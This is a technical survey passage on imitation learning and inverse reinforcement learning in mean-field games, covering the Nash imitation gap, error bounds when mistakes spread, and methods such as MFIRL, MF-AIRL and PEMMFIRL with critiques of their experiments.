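With 100 agents and ten possible states for each, a population can be in $10^{100}$ joint states. A mean-field game replaces these with ten numbers, the shares $\mu(s)$ of the population in each state. An agent's reward $r(s,a,\mu)$ and its chance $P(s'\mid s,a,\mu)$ of moving to state $s'$ depend on its own state and action and on those shares, but not on who the other agents are. If everyone follows the policy $\pi$, the shares change from one step to the next according to

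$$\mu_{t+1}(s')=\sum_s \mu_t(s)\sum_a \pi_t(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,\mu_t)$$

An equilibrium is a policy $\pi$ and a sequence of shares such that no agent can do better than $\pi$ given the shares, and the shares result from everyone following $\pi$.

Suppose commuters choose between a left and a right road, and each loses an amount equal to the share of people on their road. At equilibrium, half take each road and everyone loses 0.5. Now suppose a learner learns to always go left. A single learner among the original commuters still loses 0.5, the same as everyone else. If the whole population adopts the learned policy, everyone loses 1, and any one driver who switched to the empty road would lose almost nothing.

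For this reason Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games*, judge a learned policy by what happens when everybody uses it. Their Nash imitation gap is the most that one agent could then gain by deviating:

$$\max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\mu^{\pi})-V(\pi,\mu^{\pi})$$

Here $\mu^\pi$ is the sequence of shares that $\pi$ produces. This is the Nash gap applied to a population, and it equals 1 in the commuting example.

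A large population removes one of the problems that small games have. When Ben barges in on the narrow road, the result depends on how Ana responds, which the recordings don't show. In a mean-field game, one agent is too small for the others to respond to. If the population influences only the rewards and not how agents move between states, Ramponi and colleagues prove that cloning with an error of $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps has a gap of at most

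$$H^2\,(r_{\max}+2L_r)\,\epsilon$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $L_r$ measures how strongly rewards depend on the population. Matching occupancy measures replaces $H^2$ with $H$. Both bounds grow with $H$ as they do for a single agent, and neither contains a coverage coefficient. This is a much better guarantee than small games have.

### When mistakes spread

The guarantee gets much worse if the population also affects how agents move, as it does in a traffic jam or an epidemic. With $L_P$ for the strength of this effect, the bound for cloning becomes

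$$\epsilon\,r_{\max}H^2+c\,\epsilon\,(1+L_P)^H,\qquad c=\frac{2\,(r_{\max}+L_r)}{L_P^2}$$

The factor $(1+L_P)^H$ appears because each mistake can cause others. When a few agents make mistakes, they change the conditions for everyone, so more agents make mistakes at the next step.

An example from Ramponi and colleagues has a good state and a bad state, and agents can never leave the bad one. The demonstrators stay in the good state by always taking a safe action, but this action can fail, with a probability that rises with the share of the population in the bad state. Suppose that this probability equals the share, and that the population follows a policy that imitates the demonstrators but takes the wrong action 1% of the time. After ten steps, more than 99.9% of the population is in the bad state. If the share did not affect the safe action, the figure would be under 10%.

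An agent loses 1 for each step in the bad state, so by then the average agent has lost 4.6. Ramponi and colleagues count this whole loss as the Nash imitation gap, but by their own definition the gap is much smaller. An agent that never took the wrong action would still have lost 4.4 because of the others' mistakes, so deviating would gain it only about 0.2. Their simulation of this game therefore shows how a population's losses can grow, but it is much weaker evidence about the incentive to deviate.

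They also propose a better quantity to minimise. Earlier methods compare the learner with the demonstrators while the demonstrators' population surrounds it. Ramponi and colleagues instead compare the two when the learner's own policy drives the population, which leads to the bound

$$\left((2L_r+r_{\max})H+3L_P r_{\max}H^2\right)\epsilon$$

The table shows the number that multiplies $\epsilon$ in each bound when $r_{\max}=L_r=1$ and $L_P=0.1$.

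| | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, population affects rewards only | 7,500 | 30,000 |
| Matching occupancy, population affects rewards only | 150 | 300 |
| Cloning, population also affects movement | 49,000 | 5,500,000 |
| Matching among the demonstrators, population also affects movement | 4,700 | 550,000 |
| Matching in the learner's own population, population also affects movement | 900 | 3,300 |

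No demonstrator can earn more than 100 in 100 steps, so a bound of 5,500,000 times the error is useless unless the error is tiny. But nobody has shown that the exponential bounds are tight, and the true gap may be far smaller.

The last row looks better than it is, because $\epsilon$ has a different meaning there. It is the error measured in the learner's own population, which already includes the mistakes that have spread. In the two-state example, this error is close to its maximum of 2 after ten steps, while the error measured among the demonstrators is only 0.2. Training a learner in its own population could still help in practice, because the learner would encounter the spreading mistakes and could correct them. This requires optimising the behaviour of a whole population at once, and Ramponi and colleagues left developing a working algorithm to later research.

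### Inferring what a population wants

The earliest inverse method for mean-field games (Yang et al., 2018) treats the population as a single decision-maker that maximises its average reward. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2022) shows that this is right only when the agents cooperate fully. For example, selfish commuters may end up in a traffic jam that nobody wants, and a method that assumes the outcome is best for everyone will look for rewards that make the jam desirable.

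Their own method, MFIRL, uses the recordings to estimate the share of the population in each state. It then holds those shares fixed and looks for a reward under which the demonstrators' policy is the best choice for one individual in that population. Because MFIRL treats agents as interchangeable, one game with 100 agents supplies 100 recordings of the same policy. They tested it on five small models with 100 agents and on simulated battles between two groups of 64. They say that multi-agent GAIL and MA-AIRL scale poorly to hundreds of agents.

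MFIRL assumes that the demonstrators never make mistakes. MF-AIRL, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, describe, drops this assumption. It supposes that each agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,\mu_t)+\beta\,\mathcal H\big(\pi_t(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where the entropy $\mathcal H$ is highest when all actions are equally likely. The solution is the noisy-choice model again, with more mistakes as $\beta$ grows. When every agent chooses this way and the shares fit the resulting policy, the population is in an entropy-regularised equilibrium. If $\beta$ is large enough there is only one, so an inferred reward predicts a single pattern of behaviour. At $\beta=0$ it becomes the ordinary equilibrium.

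MF-AIRL estimates the shares by counting. If $M$ recordings give the states $s_t^1,\dots,s_t^M$ at time $t$, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu_t(s)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M \mathbb 1[s_t^j=s]$$

With 100 recordings, the estimated share for a state that holds 10% of the population is typically off by about three percentage points. Once the shares are fixed, the problem has one agent, and MF-AIRL trains a reward and a policy against each other with the same kind of discriminator as MA-AIRL. Chen and colleagues prove that if the recordings come from a unique entropy-regularised equilibrium, fixing the shares does no harm in the limit of infinitely many recordings.

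The experiments used five simulated tasks: firms investing in quality, malware spreading, a virus spreading, rock-paper-scissors, and a choice between left and right. The table shows how far the learned action probabilities were from the demonstrators', summed over all states and time steps, so lower is better.

| | MF-AIRL, no mistakes ($\beta=0$) | MFIRL, no mistakes ($\beta=0$) | MF-AIRL, some noise ($\beta=0.1$) | MFIRL, some noise ($\beta=0.1$) |
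|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Virus | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.54 | 1.80 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 9.71 | 9.36 | 7.09 | 8.40 |
| Left or right | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

MFIRL came closer than MF-AIRL to the demonstrators' policy in all five tasks when the demonstrators made no mistakes, but the result reversed in all five when they made some. In another test, with $\beta=1$, Chen and colleagues changed the rules of each task after learning the reward. MF-AIRL again came closest to the demonstrators' policy in every task, but it did not always match their return. In the virus task it earned −1.71, compared with −1.24 for the demonstrators and −2.16 for MFIRL.

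In these tests, Chen and colleagues generated the demonstrators' mistakes with the same formula that MF-AIRL assumes, and they made every agent equally noisy. The results don't show how well the method works with systematic errors or with a mixture of good and bad agents. Chen and colleagues also evaluated each learned policy among the demonstrators' population, so their tests would miss the spreading mistakes that concern Ramponi and colleagues.

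More recent work allows richer rewards and longer time spans. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) studies populations in which the share of individuals in each state stays constant, as in steady traffic. The method finds the most random policy that keeps these shares constant and matches the demonstrators' average feature values. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, this policy earns exactly what the demonstrators earn. If the demonstrators are at equilibrium, no individual can earn more, so the learned policy is an equilibrium too.

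Their features come from a kernel, a measure of similarity between situations, which can represent far more complicated rewards than a short list of features can. In a simulated routing game where drivers' preferences reverse from one state to another, the kernel-based reward gave less than a tenth of the error in the recovered policy that a linear reward with about as many parameters did.

Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, extend the approach to agents who maximise their long-run average reward without discounting the future. The recovered policies closely matched those of the simulated demonstrators in a malware model and a consumer choice model. *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026) gives a method for cooperative populations.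 Each agent's action depends linearly on its own state and the population's average state, so two matrices describe every agent's behaviour, regardless of the population's size.

Both kernel papers assume that the learner knows the population's shares and that the demonstrators are at equilibrium. If the demonstrators were flawed, the learned policy would still earn as much reward as theirs but might not be stable.

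### When the agents are not interchangeable

Chen and colleagues describe the agents in a mean-field game as "identical, indistinguishable, and interchangeable". A population whose agents differ in skill can violate this assumption without the overall figures revealing it.

Suppose half the drivers on a route with ten turnings are experienced and miss each turning 2% of the time, while the other half are new and miss each one 30% of the time. Drivers who miss a turning never rejoin the route. Overall, 16% of drivers miss the first turning. Only about 3% of those remaining miss the tenth, because nearly all of them are experienced. A mean-field policy can vary with time but not from driver to driver, so it can reproduce the share of drivers on the route at every turning only by making every driver more careful along the way.

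The inferred reward then has to account for drivers becoming more careful, although no individual driver did. If a new slip road let the whole population join just before the tenth turning, the model would predict that 3% of drivers miss it, when 16% actually would.

One remedy is to make an agent's type part of its state, so that the model has separate population shares for, say, experienced and new drivers. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* that existing models of this kind require the types to be specified in advance, and records such as taxi journeys don't contain them. Adding types also requires a new proof that an equilibrium exists and is unique.

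Their method, PEMMFIRL, infers a hidden type $m$ from each recording. It estimates the shares $\mu(s\mid m)$ for each type by weighting each recording by the probability that it belongs to that type, and it learns a reward that depends on $m$. An extra training term encourages rewards that make different types behave recognisably differently, because otherwise the learned reward could be the same for every type. In simulated versions of the virus, malware and investment tasks, PEMMFIRL came much closer to the demonstrators than MF-AIRL, which cannot distinguish between types.

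PEMMFIRL handles recordings pooled from several populations better than recordings of one mixed population, because it gives each type its own mean-field game, in which agents respond only to the distribution of their own type. A cautious driver would respond only to the distribution of other cautious drivers, even though all drivers use the same roads. Types also differ in what agents want but not in how well they pursue it, so the model would attribute a new driver's missed turns to preference rather than lack of skill.

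PEMMFIRL came closest to a real population in a test on taxis in part of Queens, New York. The passengers' journeys came from a month of real records, but Chen and colleagues assumed that each driver had one of two types of preference and took the basic formula for drivers' rewards from an earlier economic model. In simulation, the learned prices and policy raised drivers' average profits by 2.3% to 3.4% and reduced the number of passengers served by 0.4% to 0.7%. This result is about pricing and doesn't test whether the method recovers what real drivers want or how they differ.

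Other mean-field methods have gone further in modelling real populations. Yang and colleagues used theirs to model the behaviour of social-media users, and *Nonlocal Mean Field Schrödinger Bridge with Learned Interactions* (2026) cites a 2024 study in *Transportation Science* that combines mean-field games with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to model traffic flow. But Yang and colleagues' method assumes that everyone is alike and cooperates, so fitting it to a real population doesn't show that a learner can tell skilled members from unskilled ones.
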